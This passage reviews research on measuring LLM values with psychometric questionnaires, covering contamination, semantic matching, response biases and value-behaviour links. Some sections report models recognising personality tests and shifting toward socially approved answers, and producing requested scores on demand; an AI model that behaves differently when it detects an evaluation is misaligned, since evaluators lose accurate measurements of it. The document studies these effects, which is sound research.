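*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap by comparing the items of four questionnaires with short definitions of what they measure. Its definition of power was almost word for word the one in Yehudai and colleagues' prompt. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between items and definitions was 0.41 for the PVQ-40, 0.32 and 0.30 for questionnaires on personality and morality, and 0.19 for one on manipulative and callous traits, so the PVQ-40 is the easiest of the four to answer by matching items to a definition.

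*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes how such matching can go wrong. In the study, language models answered surveys as people described in detailed personas. Some items covered how well these people did their assigned work, and others covered how much they helped beyond it. The two sets of items overlap in wording. The models tended to reduce the persona to one general quality, such as "hardworking", and rate both sets similarly, so the two sets correlated too strongly. Likewise, a model told to value tradition could give similar ratings to the items on tradition and conformity.

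Pure matching would still get some details wrong. For example, Pellert and colleagues' embeddings put stimulation closer to hedonism than people's answers do. If the maps of value-prompted models repeated such errors, that would be good evidence for matching. Neither Rozen and colleagues nor Yehudai and colleagues report such a comparison.

### Do people's answers follow meaning too?

The human circle may come partly from the meaning of the items, so a model's circle would not necessarily be an artefact even if it came entirely from that meaning.

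Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, computed how similar the items were in widely used surveys of leadership, motivation and work. These similarities explained 60% to 86% of the variation in real employees' response patterns. The language software they used predates large language models, so a chatbot's knowledge of psychology could not have contributed to the result.

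The idea has since become known as the semantic theory of survey response. According to *Culture Blind Leadership Research*, the theory predicts how the answers to different items relate to one another, not how high anyone will score. An MDS map of values represents only those relations. Ravenda, Preti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs*, found similar results for other questionnaires. For 95% of the items on a scale of depression, anxiety and stress, the item with the most strongly correlated answers was among the three most similar in meaning. The same was true for 82% of the items on a personality questionnaire.

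Human answers can still reflect real values, because holding a coherent set of values produces much the same correlations as merely answering similar sentences alike. *Measuring the menu, not the food* notes that people differ in how closely their answers follow the meaning of the items.

There is also good evidence that the meaning of the items doesn't fully explain the correlations in people's answers. Strack and Dobewall found a far stronger growth–protection axis in Austria than in Turkey, although both samples answered translations of the same items. If meaning fixed the correlations, the axis should be about equally strong in both places. Translation and careless answering could explain part of the gap, but it is so large that the people in the two samples must also have differed in some way that isn't in the text of the items.

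So a match between a model's map and the human map is weaker evidence of a human-like value structure than it first appears. The questionnaire's wording partly shapes both maps, which would make them similar even if the model knew nothing else about people.

### Do models remember the questionnaire?

Schwartz's theory and questionnaires have been online for decades, and thousands of papers cite them, so a model could have memorised the questionnaire items or the theory's circular arrangement of values.

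Han, Song and colleagues tested 21 models for such memories. They first gave each model the name of a questionnaire and an item number, and asked for the item's exact text. On the PVQ-40, the models' answers averaged 0.37 in similarity to the real items. Schwartz's definitions of the values score 0.41, so the models did no better than someone who knew what the questionnaire measures but had never seen it.

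Next, the researchers hid the most important word of each item and asked the models to fill it in. The models succeeded on 57% of the PVQ-40 items, compared with 31% to 35% on the other three questionnaires. Han, Song and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation. It may be, but each PVQ-40 portrait is two sentences long and tends to make its point twice, so a good reader could guess many of the missing words. Testing the models on newly written portraits in the same style would show how many words they can guess without memorisation. The researchers had no such set, so they used their weakest models for comparison, and even those scored about 41%.

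The models were much better at saying what each item measures. Choosing among the ten values, they scored 0.91 on an accuracy measure where random guessing scores 0.1. They could also pick the answer that would produce a requested score. On the six-point scale, they missed by 0.35 points on average, compared with 2.17 for random answers.

These figures are a serious warning for anyone who wants to use the questionnaire as a test whose purpose a model cannot recognize. They are weaker evidence about memorization, because the PVQ-40 items state their values openly. A person who had never heard of Schwartz could match most of the items to a list of ten values, and would know to answer "very much like me" for a high score.

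Rewritten items give a better test, because a model can't have memorised text that did not exist when it was trained. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, rewrote all 40 items so that each still described the same value but named it less directly. They gave both versions to eight models without a value prompt, and measured what share of the variation in each model's ratings depended on which value an item described. That share averaged 53% for the original items and 43% for the rewritten ones, compared with the 23% that random groups of items would give.

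About two thirds of the excess over chance therefore remained after the rewriting. The drop occurred in only five of the eight models and could be due to chance (p = 0.078). This kind of consistency evidently doesn't require exact memory of the items. But the language models could still recognise the values behind most of the rewritten items. Their accuracy fell only from 0.70 to 0.63, while a program that matched embeddings to definitions fell from 78% to 43% correct.

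Song and colleagues measured whether items for the same value get similar ratings, but not whether items for neighbouring values do. Nobody appears to have repeated the full circle test with value prompts and rewritten items. Even that test would not rule out that a model identifies tradition in an unfamiliar sentence and then places it next to conformity because Schwartz's papers do.

Rozen and colleagues wondered whether models acquire their value profiles when they first learn to predict text, or in the later training that turns them into assistants. Song and colleagues provided a partial answer by comparing four models before and after instruction tuning. On the original items, the share of variation that depended on the value rose from 42% to 61%. On the rewritten items, it stayed at 45%. Much of the consistency was therefore present before tuning, and tuning strengthened it only where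 the value was easy to recognise. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from only four pairs of models.

### Neighbouring values in ordinary text

If models have learned which values are close, this should also show when they read something other than a questionnaire. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 short Russian texts, a hundred for each of Schwartz's ten values. In one, the writer insists that people must study and gain knowledge on their own, which expresses self-direction. The researchers gave 20 models the names of the ten values, without definitions, and asked them to name the value that each text expresses most clearly.

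The models chose the right value 68% of the time. Of their 6,153 mistakes, 50.9% were a value next to the correct one, and only 6.4% were the opposite value. Because models use some value names more than others, Chetvergov and colleagues calculated what to expect if each model had made the same number of mistakes and used each wrong name as often as it actually did, but at random. Neighbours would then have made up 24.4% of the mistakes and opposites 10.8%.

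These texts came from online messages and collections of ethical problems, so the models could not rely on memory of the PVQ items. The models treat neighbouring values as alike in another language and another task. *Steering Geometry* (2026) reports a related pattern inside models. Researchers can represent each value as a direction in a model's internal activity, and these directions are similar for compatible values and dissimilar or opposed for conflicting ones.

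Confusion between neighbouring values is too rare to produce the wave by itself. Suppose that a model told to value tradition gives top ratings to every item that it takes to be about tradition and low ratings to all others. At the error rates in the Russian texts, it would mistake about 8% of each neighbouring value's items for tradition items, so the neighbours' average scores would rise only about 8% of the way from the low rating to the top one. Questionnaire items are probably easier to tell apart than online messages, which would make the rise even smaller. In Rozen and colleagues' data, however, the neighbours scored nearly as high as the named value. The models must therefore have given high ratings to items about conformity without mistaking them for items about tradition.

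The mistakes were also mostly in one direction, which closeness of meaning alone can't explain. The models labelled 29.5% of the texts about universalism as benevolence, but only 2.9% of those about benevolence as universalism. They tended to read a demand for equal treatment of everyone as kindness towards particular people. One model mislabelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. Such a model might give nearly the same answers whichever of the two values the prompt names, and the map would then place the values close together only because the model confuses them.

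Two human annotators working independently chose the same value for only 62.4% of the texts. Chetvergov and colleagues do not report whether these disagreements, like the models' errors, were mostly between neighbouring values. If they were, the models' errors would mainly reflect overlaps in the texts' meaning that affect human readers too. The task may also have been easier for models than labelling natural text, because the researchers kept only texts that two other language models had labelled identically.

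### Do models know which attitudes go together in people?

Some attitudes go together in people even though the statements that express them are unrelated in meaning. Among Americans, for example, agreeing that the government should prioritise climate change correlates at 0.58 with agreeing that more guns are bad for society. A model that predicts such correlations must have learned something about people, because the correlations can't be worked out from what the statements mean.

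Ma and Powell tested this with GPT-4o in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025). They had 376 American adults rate their agreement with 64 statements on many social topics. They then told GPT-4o how someone had answered one statement and asked it to predict that person's answer to another, for every pair of statements and every possible answer. The correlations in its predictions matched the human ones well (r = 0.77). When they kept only pairs with dissimilar wording, the match fell slightly, to 0.72.

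Wording still influenced GPT-4o's estimates. The model tended to overestimate the link between statements that sounded alike but were only weakly related in people, and to underestimate links between statements that sounded different. It also exaggerated correlations in general. The human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, while many of GPT-4o's were close to −1 or 1.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with whole questionnaires in *From Five Dimensions to Many*. They gave several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the answers of 816 Chinese participants to 20 personality questions. The models then had to answer nine other questionnaires as each participant, on subjects such as stress, resilience and coping with uncertainty. The correlations in the models' answers explained more than 88% of the variation in the human correlations, and matched them much better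 than predictions based on similarity of meaning.

The models' correlations were again larger than the human ones. Gemini's were about 1.4 times as large, so a human correlation of 0.30 became roughly 0.43. The factor was the same when Gemini answered every item separately, which rules out the influence of its earlier answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models answer as idealised participants, without the random errors that weaken correlations in human data. A model that stereotyped all anxious people as poor at coping would also produce correlations that have the right sign but are too large.

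Neither study measured Schwartz's values, so their results apply to the circle only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because the task is much the same: inferring other things about a person from one fact. It would be odd if models could infer views on guns from views on the climate but could only match words when the questions are about tradition and conformity. Still, it is hard to tell whether the models are using knowledge of people or knowledge of psychology. Textbooks and papers report which personality traits go with anxiety, and a model may have learned the correlations from them instead of from the way people write.

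### How could an experiment separate the explanations?

The three explanations are compatible, and all of them probably contribute. They are hard to separate because they mostly predict the same thing. Schwartz placed values with similar goals next to each other, similar goals are described in similar sentences, and people's answers broadly agree with his theory. A useful experiment has to test cases where the explanations predict different results.

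The easiest step is to build a simulated respondent that rates items only by their similarity in meaning to the prompt. For each value phrase in Rozen and colleagues' list, a program would compute the phrase's similarity to each of the 57 items, convert it into a rating and run the usual analysis. The disparity between the resulting map and the human map would serve as a baseline. If that disparity were 0.15, the value-prompted models would have shown only that they can tell which sentences are alike. Pellert and colleagues' result of 0.28 suggests that the simulated respondent would do somewhat worse, but their method compares items with one another and not with a prompt.

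Researchers could also reuse the answers that Rozen and colleagues collected. They could compare each model's 171 correlations with three sets of predictions at once: the similarities from embeddings, the distances on Schwartz's theoretical circle and the correlations measured in people. Embeddings leave 45% of the variation in the human correlations unexplained, so the comparison could show which set the models' correlations match most closely. However, some of that 45% is noise, so the result might not be decisive.

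A control from research on detecting values in text could help test whether models rely on Schwartz's theory when they answer questionnaires. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) compares Schwartz's circle of nineteen values with circles that put the same values in random order. A researcher could describe to the model an invented society whose values follow one of these random orders, then prompt it to answer as members who hold particular values. A model that relies on the meaning of the items would still produce Schwartz's order. Answers that followed the invented order would show that a model can fill in a questionnaire from a theory, but not that it does so when the prompt doesn't mention one.

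The most informative tests come from real populations that depart from the theory. In Wang, Zhu and colleagues' Chinese sample, for instance, benevolence-dependability lay far from benevolence-caring, although the two are neighbours in the theory and have similar definitions. If a model given value prompts for Chinese respondents moved benevolence-dependability to the same place on its map, neither the theory nor the wording would explain the move, so the model's output would have to reflect information about how these people answer. The test would need human data published after the model's training, because the result could otherwise have been in the training data.

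## How much do wording and response habits shape the scores?

A rating of 5 on a benevolence item may reflect the item's content, but it may also reflect the preceding conversation or a tendency to choose high numbers or answers that people approve of. Psychologists see all these influences in human respondents too, but some are much stronger in language models.

Wording or a response habit can distort the map of values only if its effect varies from run to run. Suppose a model adds half a point to every benevolence rating, whatever the prompt. Its default value profile is then wrong, but the map stays the same, because correlations depend only on how far each score is from that value's average across runs.

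### Do value scores survive a change of topic?

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave the PVQ-40 to 21 models after short conversations unrelated to values. A second copy of the model played a user, who opened with a request about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After three more messages, the tested copy received a questionnaire item. The researchers shuffled the answer options. They also attached each item separately to the same conversation, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

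For models without a persona, researchers correlated the ten value scores after a conversation on one topic with the scores after a conversation on another. The average correlation was 0.84 for the most stable model, an instruction-tuned Mixtral, and 0.47 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B. In people, value profiles correlated at 0.66 between the ages of 10 and 12 and at 0.59 between 20 and 28. So a few messages about chess or grammar changed some models' priorities more than the years from 20 to 28 changed people's.

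The models did worse when they had to play different people. Kovač and colleagues had them play 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people, and checked whether the personas kept the same order on each value from one topic to the next. The highest correlations were 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people, below the human figures of 0.57 and 0.66. In the steadiest model, the correlation for the fictional characters fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to 0.16 after 43. The characters had drifted towards a common profile, though each one's ranking of values stayed fairly steady over those messages.

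These models are now old. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) reported a more favourable result in the same year. It compared answers to 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, such as euthanasia and women's rights, across paraphrases, related questions, answer formats and four languages. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so. On related questions about one topic, the average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3, on a scale where complete reversals score about 0.46.

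The comparison favours the models, though. People gave a single answer, so a switch from yes to no counted as a complete reversal. For models, the researchers used the probability of each answer, so a model whose probability of "yes" falls from 0.6 to 0.4 adds little to the score, even though its preferred answer has also changed.

Newer tests suggest that comparisons between models are steadier than any one model's score. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two defensible actions in scenarios about cultural values, such as traditional versus secular ones. The order of the models held across roles, topics, temperatures and two languages, although their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. This supports ranking models against each other more than it supports claiming that a particular model puts security above stimulation, because a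 shift of that size could easily reverse the order of two values.

The effect of wording also depends on the task. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt had a moderate effect on self-reported values and very little effect on decisions guided by a stated value. But GPT-5.1's ranking of moral statements depended heavily on the wording.

A model's answer to an item can change even when the prompt stays the same. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, happened to give three items twice to each of 50 models, with identical prompts at temperature 1. The two answers matched in 70.5% of cases. Averages were much steadier. Over 35 items that each appeared in two questionnaires, the models' average scores correlated at 0.915. A value score on the PVQ-RR averages only three items, so a single run gives a noisy profile.

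### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Personality questionnaires often contain pairs of opposites, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". Someone who agrees with both is probably not responding to their content. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) used such items to compare three models with about a million people. Its measure is 0 for a respondent who treats both kinds of item consistently and 4 for one who fully agrees with everything. People averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5.

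Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, repeated this kind of test on 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. They describe an answer x as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the middle of the scale, θ is the respondent's real level of the trait, b is a general lean towards high or low answers, and ε is random error. The sign k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on the ordinary items will have low averages on the reversed ones. If respondents differ mainly in b, the two averages will rise and fall together.

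The two averages correlated between −0.69 and −0.82 on the five main personality traits in 20,993 people, but between +0.61 and +0.81 in the models. Meyer and colleagues calculate that the general lean towards agreeing or disagreeing accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models in these two components, compared with 9% to 16% for people. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement. The ten proprietary models leaned less than the open ones but still differed from people.

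The PVQ has no reversed items. Every portrait describes someone who cares about the value, so a high rating always raises the score, and high scores across the questionnaire could reflect either a genuine concern for values in general or a tendency to give high ratings. This tendency can also make the scores look more reliable than they are. The models' answers to different items had an average correlation of 0.61 on questionnaires with few or no reversed items, but near zero on questionnaires with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items. Three items with an average correlation of 0.61 have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.82, well above the 0.60 that researchers accept for the PVQ-RR's three-item scales.

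Hyland and colleagues found acceptable alphas for 16 of 19 values when GPT-4o-mini saw all 57 items at once. But a run that happened to begin with high ratings may have continued with them, which would raise alpha for every value even if the model had no steady priorities. Checking whether items for unrelated values correlated almost as strongly as items for the same value would show whether this happened. Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and attitudes to risk, so the size of this tendency on value questionnaires is unknown.

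### Favouring an option's position

Models also favour certain positions in a list of options. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models choose between two responses to a situation and showed every pair in both orders. All 18 model configurations with enough usable answers significantly preferred one position. The preference was usually small, with option A chosen between 39% and 66% of the time (median 52%). Didenko and colleagues cite a larger one from an experiment by Brucks and Toubia, in which GPT-4 chose the same position up to 92% of the time.

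Repeating a prompt does not remove such a preference, because every run contains it. In an analysis by Žatuchin, going from 1 to 20 repetitions raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Changing the order of the options works better. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half of the items. Nobody has tested this yet, but it would suit the PVQ well because it needs no new items.

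### Giving the approved answer

Even a respondent who reads every item carefully can choose answers that make a good impression. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by varying how many items of a 100-item personality questionnaire a model was given at once. When GPT-4 was given one item at a time, most of its scores were near the middle of the five-point scale. When it was given twenty, it scored higher on extraversion, conscientiousness, openness and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism. The shift averaged 0.82 points, or 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. Scores for all eight models shifted in the socially desirable direction, and those of the larger and newer models tended to shift further.

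A tendency to agree with items could produce part of this shift, so the researchers also wrote a version in which every item was reversed. GPT-4's scores moved by 0.37 points on that version, compared with 0.76 on a version with no reversed items. If the tendency to agree shifts the two versions' scores equally far in opposite directions, it cancels out in their average. The average shift of about 0.57 points, most of the effect, would then come from giving socially approved answers.

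Meyer and colleagues' lean b does not include the habit of giving socially approved answers. A model that claims to be agreeable will accept "I am kind" and reject "I am cruel", just as an agreeable person would, so their method counts approved answers as part of the trait. Their models scored near the middle on most traits, as GPT-4 did when Salecha and colleagues gave it one item at a time. Meyer and colleagues mainly presented items that way too, so their result does not necessarily contradict Salecha and colleagues' findings.

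### Do models recognise the test?

Salecha and colleagues think the shift occurs because the model can recognise a personality test from several items together. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source of five random items with over 90% accuracy. When GPT-4 saw only one item but was told that it was taking such a test, its scores shifted about as much as when it saw five items at once. This result is the stronger evidence, since the model had no other items to keep its answers consistent with. It shows that information about the test changes the answers, but not why. A model could have learned from human surveys that people usually describe themselves favourably.

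Newer models have learned more about these tests. Han and colleagues tested whether models had memorized four questionnaires, including the PVQ-40, and found that GPT-5 could fill in 79% of hidden key words, up from 40% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 could also identify what almost every item measures and choose answers that produced a requested score, with an average error of only 0.10 points. These experiments tested ability and don't show that a model uses this knowledge without being asked.

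Familiarity with a questionnaire may affect models' ordinary answers. In Meyer and colleagues' 2026 data, the models' general lean was smaller on the personality questionnaire (0.30 on average) than on the tests of attitudes to risk (0.51). Meyer and colleagues suggest that the training text contains more about personality tests and how people answer them. If so, a well-known questionnaire such as the PVQ-40 could produce unusually coherent answers because the model has learned how a coherent respondent fills it in.

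Recognizing the questionnaire should affect the default profile most. The socially approved answers on a value questionnaire are roughly the ones most people give, rating benevolence high and power low. A model that imitates a well-behaved respondent will therefore also produce the common human ranking. Repeating Salecha and colleagues' experiment with the PVQ could show how much of the ranking comes from this imitation, by comparing the results when items are presented one at a time and all together.

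### What does centring remove?

Centring removes the effect of agreeing with every item, because that habit raises all of a respondent's ratings by the same amount. But if approved answering raises benevolence and universalism by 0.8 and lowers power and achievement by 0.8, the overall average stays the same (provided each value counts equally), so centring removes none of the effect. The table applies the same reasoning to other habits.

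| Habit | Effect on the ratings | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with every item equally | Raises all values by the same amount | Gone |
| Favouring one end of a scale that always runs the same way | Raises or lowers all values by the same amount | Gone |
| Favouring one position when the options are shuffled | Adds random error to each item | Remains, but shrinks when researchers average over many orders |
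| Choosing mostly extreme answers | Exaggerates differences between values | Remains |
| Giving approved answers | Raises some values and lowers others | Remains, except for any part that all values share |

Subtracting a model's average rating can't fully correct even an agreement habit if the habit pushes ratings to the top of the scale. If a model gives 6 to every item on benevolence, universalism and self-direction, its ratings show no differences among those values, and subtraction can't recover them.

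For the correlations, an agreement habit matters when it varies with the prompt. A model might agree more readily when it plays someone who values conformity than when it plays someone who values independence. If s is the variance of the habit divided by the variance of a value score, and the habit is unrelated to the values themselves, a raw correlation r becomes

(r + s) / (1 + s)

When s is 1, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours rises to 0.75, and one of −0.5 between opposites rises to 0.25. The order of the correlations is unchanged, so ordinal MDS gives the same map. But opposite values now correlate positively, so they no longer appear to conflict. Centring would largely restore the negative correlation.

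### One dimension behind 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues looked for response habits that researchers had not thought of in advance. They gave 50 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 45 questionnaires on personality, emotions, thinking styles, mental health, attitudes and values. The models answered one item per request. The researchers summarised each questionnaire with one score, based on the main pattern of differences between the models' answers, then used principal component analysis to look for patterns across the 45 scores.

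The largest component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models, and the second largest for 12.0%. The first correlated above 0.5, ignoring sign, with 32 of the 45 questionnaire scores. These included scores for empathy, mindfulness and difficulty in controlling emotions, which measure quite different things in people. Models from the same company could score far apart on this component, with GPT-5.4 at 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro at −10.34, the lowest of all the models.

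To interpret the component, Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer again as a typical human. The variance of an item's answers across models fell by about 61% on average. They then scored each model on the items whose variance had fallen, giving more weight to those where it had fallen most. These scores correlated at 0.864 with the component. Much of the component therefore concerns items on which models disagree when answering for themselves but agree more when answering as a typical human. Many of these items describe inner experience, such as hearing a voice in one's head while reading.

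Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis then rated 300 items on six properties. When the analysis took all six into account, two were related to the component. Models with high scores on it agreed more with items about inner life (a standardised coefficient of 0.23) and less with items that make a person look good (−0.41). The researchers conclude that the component partly reflects how readily a model claims human experiences and partly how far it gives socially approved answers. The explanation is incomplete, since the six properties together explain only 22.1% of the variation in how items relate to the component.

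A tendency to agree with items regardless of their content may also contribute, and none of the six properties captures it. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, where answers usually run from 1, "very true for me", to 4, "very false for me". If the study kept that order, high-scoring models agreed with those items as well, and the component would be closer to a general tendency to say yes. Reducing every questionnaire to its main pattern also makes a shared habit stand out. The 47.1% is a share of the variance in those summaries, and the share in the individual answers could be much smaller.

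### What does this mean for value questionnaires?

Only one of the 45 questionnaires measures Schwartz's values. Its main factor accounted for 20% of the variation in the models' answers to its 30 first-person items, compared with 60% for an anxiety questionnaire. A single tendency thus dominates answers about values much less than answers about symptoms. This fits Schwartz's theory, which needs at least two dimensions to describe values.

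Some value items are still clearly vulnerable. Two of the 20 items whose variance fell most under the human instruction came from the Schwartz questionnaire. When the models answered for themselves, their answers varied almost 16 times as much for "I seek out pleasure in life" and 13 times as much for "I value my creativity and individuality". A low hedonism score may therefore mean that the model avoids claiming to feel pleasure, rather than that it considers pleasure unimportant.

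Centring would not correct this, because the reluctance lowers scores for some values more than others. The drop is presumably largest on items about enjoyment and excitement, and smallest on items about equality or rules. A model's default profile would then favour universalism and conformity even if the model did not prioritise them. This effect could partly explain why Elyoseph found that four models gave universalism more weight than people do, although Elyoseph asked the models about their design, not their experience.

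This result has less bearing on the circle of values because Plisiecki and colleagues studied differences between models, while Rozen and colleagues and Yehudai and colleagues mapped the variation within one model under different prompts. A model's usual willingness to claim experiences doesn't affect a comparison between prompts unless the prompts change it.

### Does a value prompt lessen these problems or hide them?

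Value prompts probably reduce the problem of claimed experience. Both Rozen and colleagues and Yehudai and colleagues told the model to answer as a person, so it could rate pleasure as important without claiming to feel any. Plisiecki and colleagues' instruction to answer as a typical human worked in much the same way, reducing disagreement between models by 61%. But asking for a typical human itself encourages uniform answers, so that figure overstates what a value prompt would achieve.

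Value prompts also make instability harder to see. If the real differences between personas on a value have variance V, and everything that changes from one conversation to the next has variance E, the expected correlation between two conversations is

V / (V + E)

The best model's correlation of 0.43 for Tolkien's characters implies that E is about 1.3 times V. If value prompts spread the scores three times as widely, V would be nine times as large and the correlation would rise to 0.87, even though the topic of conversation disturbed the answers just as much. A wider spread of scores could also explain why temperature had only a tiny effect on Rozen and colleagues' value-prompted maps.

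The wording of the instruction also matters. Moore and colleagues added only the name of a value to items from a 21-item PVQ and found that unrelated names often changed the answers more than the relevant one. They concluded that the models could not be steered towards Schwartz's values. Later results with full instructions contradict that conclusion and are consistent with Yehudai and colleagues' finding that definitions help. General personas did not help either. Sühr and colleagues gave their three models 100 personas with descriptions such as "I love to hike", but the answers still did not separate into the five personality factors found in people.

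A prompt can move a model's scores as intended even when its answers contradict each other. *MindShift* (2025) tested models on the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire. The scores of large instruction-tuned models moved in the prompted direction at least 95% of the time. The MMPI also has scales that detect contradictory answers, and some models scored above the limit at which psychologists reject a person's results. The PVQ has no such scales, so a researcher using it could miss this problem.

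Giving socially approved answers is the response habit most likely to mimic part of the value circle. A model prompted to value power may stop favoring such answers and rate all the less admirable items higher, including those on achievement, while rating benevolence and universalism items lower. A prompt to value benevolence would do the reverse. Self-enhancement and self-transcendence would then end up on opposite sides of the map even if the model distinguished only between more and less admirable answers.

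However, differences in approval alone would arrange the values along a line, and a circle needs a second axis. The axis from openness to conservation is the better test, because seeking adventure and obeying rules are both respectable. A match with the human map on that axis would be hard to attribute to approval alone. Neither central study reports how well its maps match the human one on each axis separately.

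Kovač and colleagues found that their personas became more alike as the conversation went on, but Rozen and colleagues and Yehudai and colleagues both gave the questionnaire together with the value prompt. Putting forty messages about chess between the prompt and the first item would show whether the circle lasts longer than the instruction's immediate effect.

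## Do questionnaire values carry over to behaviour?

Much of what researchers call behaviour is another set of questionnaire answers, such as how often the model says it helps others or how likely it says it is to donate to an animal charity. Some studies come closer to action by having the model choose between two described responses to a problem, or write its own. Only a few give it a task to carry out, such as turning over cards in a game of risk. The links between values and behaviour look most human when the measure of behaviour is most like a questionnaire.

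### Yes-or-no statements

Yehudai and colleagues began with statements that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2023 to characterise a model's persona. The statements cover personality, politics, religion, ethics and personal interests. One about an interest in sports reads "I like following my favorite teams and sports throughout the season." Each model answered yes or no to 50 statements per topic under each of the ten value prompts, and the researchers calculated how often its answers matched the trait in question.

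They then combined the ten prompts into the four higher-order values. As in people, prompts for conservation and self-enhancement produced more agreement with conservative politics than prompts for openness and self-transcendence did. Opposing higher-order values correlated negatively.

These correlations are across topics, not respondents. Two higher-order values correlate negatively if one produces a lot of agreement on the topics where the other produces little. The result shows that a short prompt about one value changes answers on politics and ethics in a sensible direction. The researchers had no human answers to the same statements, so they couldn't tell whether the changes are as large as the differences between people.

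### Five questionnaires about behaviour

For the main test, Yehudai and colleagues used five instruments with published human data. The scores in the table are averages over the seven models, with the lowest and highest model scores in brackets. A score of 100 is a perfect match.

| Instrument | What the respondent answers | Human data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity game | Whether to keep 15 shekels or give them up for others | 46 Israeli business students | 77.7 (59.4 to 87.9) |
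| Everyday behaviour | How often they did 85 things in the past year | 1,857 people in four countries | 72.5 (60.1 to 78.5) |
| Big Five | How well 60 items describe their personality | 246 Israeli psychology students | 64.4 (54.9 to 70.6) |
| Donation causes | How likely they are to give to nine kinds of cause | 1,318 Australian and American donors | 45.2 (36.9 to 49.8) |
| Prosocialness | How often they help, share and comfort | 585 young Italians | 39.1 (−4.1 to 60.4) |

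The charity game comes closest to a real decision. A player who gives up 15 shekels sends 15 to a partner and another 15 to a social cause. But the model has no money to lose, so its choice is only hypothetical. The everyday behaviour questionnaire covers a past year that the model did not have, and the Big Five questionnaire measures personality rather than behaviour.

The researchers correlate each of the ten values with each behaviour across the simulated population. They take the same correlations from human studies, and the score is the correlation between the two sets. A high score means, for example, that the values which go with donating in people also go with donating in the model. The score does not measure how generously or helpfully a model answers.

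The score does not depend on how strongly values correlate with behaviour. Suppose that giving correlates with benevolence at 0.3, tradition at 0.1 and power at −0.2 in people, and at 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6 in a model. The score would be 100, even though values would almost determine the model's giving and only slightly influence people's. The score therefore cannot show whether a model exaggerates the influence of stated values, which models tend to do, as Suchecki and Florès found with attitudes.

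Some of the tables are also very small. Prosocialness is a single score, so its table appears to have only ten entries, one per value. Even if the ten were independent, a correlation between two such lists would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level. No model reached that on prosocialness. Yehudai and colleagues still mark six of the seven results as significant, because the resampling test they also used for the maps doesn't account for how few values there are. The human correlations in the charity game are uncertain too, each with a margin of error of nearly 0.3, because only 46 students took part.

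Llama 3 8B scored −4.1 on prosocialness, so its links between values and helping did not resemble the human ones. The score was still only 1.0 when every value prompt had an equal share, so the mixture of prompts does not explain the failure. Yet the model scored 74.4 on everyday behaviour, above the average. One possible reason is that its answers described it as helpful under almost every prompt, which would leave little variation to correlate with anything. The average answers under each prompt would show whether this is right, but the paper does not give them.

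A human-like value map did not guarantee human-like links to behaviour. Mixtral had the best average fit on the value map but the second-lowest average on the five behaviour instruments (51.5). GPT-OSS-20B had the worst map fit and the third-best behaviour average (63.8). The correlation between map scores and behaviour averages was about −0.2, but seven models are too few for this to be evidence of a relationship in either direction. The mixture of prompts that gave the best maps, with more than half of the runs unprompted, scored slightly lower on behaviour than a mixture with equal shares (59.8 against 61.1).

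### One prompt behind both sets of answers

Yehudai and colleagues measured values with a questionnaire and behaviour with a charity game, in separate runs that had only the prompt in common. If power scores correlate with keeping the money, it is therefore because the prompt about power raises both. The researchers could have replaced the questionnaire scores with the name of the prompted value and obtained much the same pattern.

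In human studies, the same person fills in both questionnaires without being told what to value, so a correlation between the answers is evidence about what that person was like before the study. In the simulated population, the researchers supplied the value and the model inferred its answers from it.

One of their experiments partly removes this difference. The model received a PVQ-40 that a value-prompted model had filled in, instead of a value prompt, and then answered the behaviour questionnaires. It had to infer the person's values from 40 ratings, much as a psychologist would. The average score was 59.0 with the value prompt alone, 41.5 with the completed questionnaire alone, and 55.6 with both.

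The average hides a sharp split between the models:

| Model | Value prompt only | Completed questionnaire only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.6 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.5 | 60.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51.1 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.9 | 18.4 |
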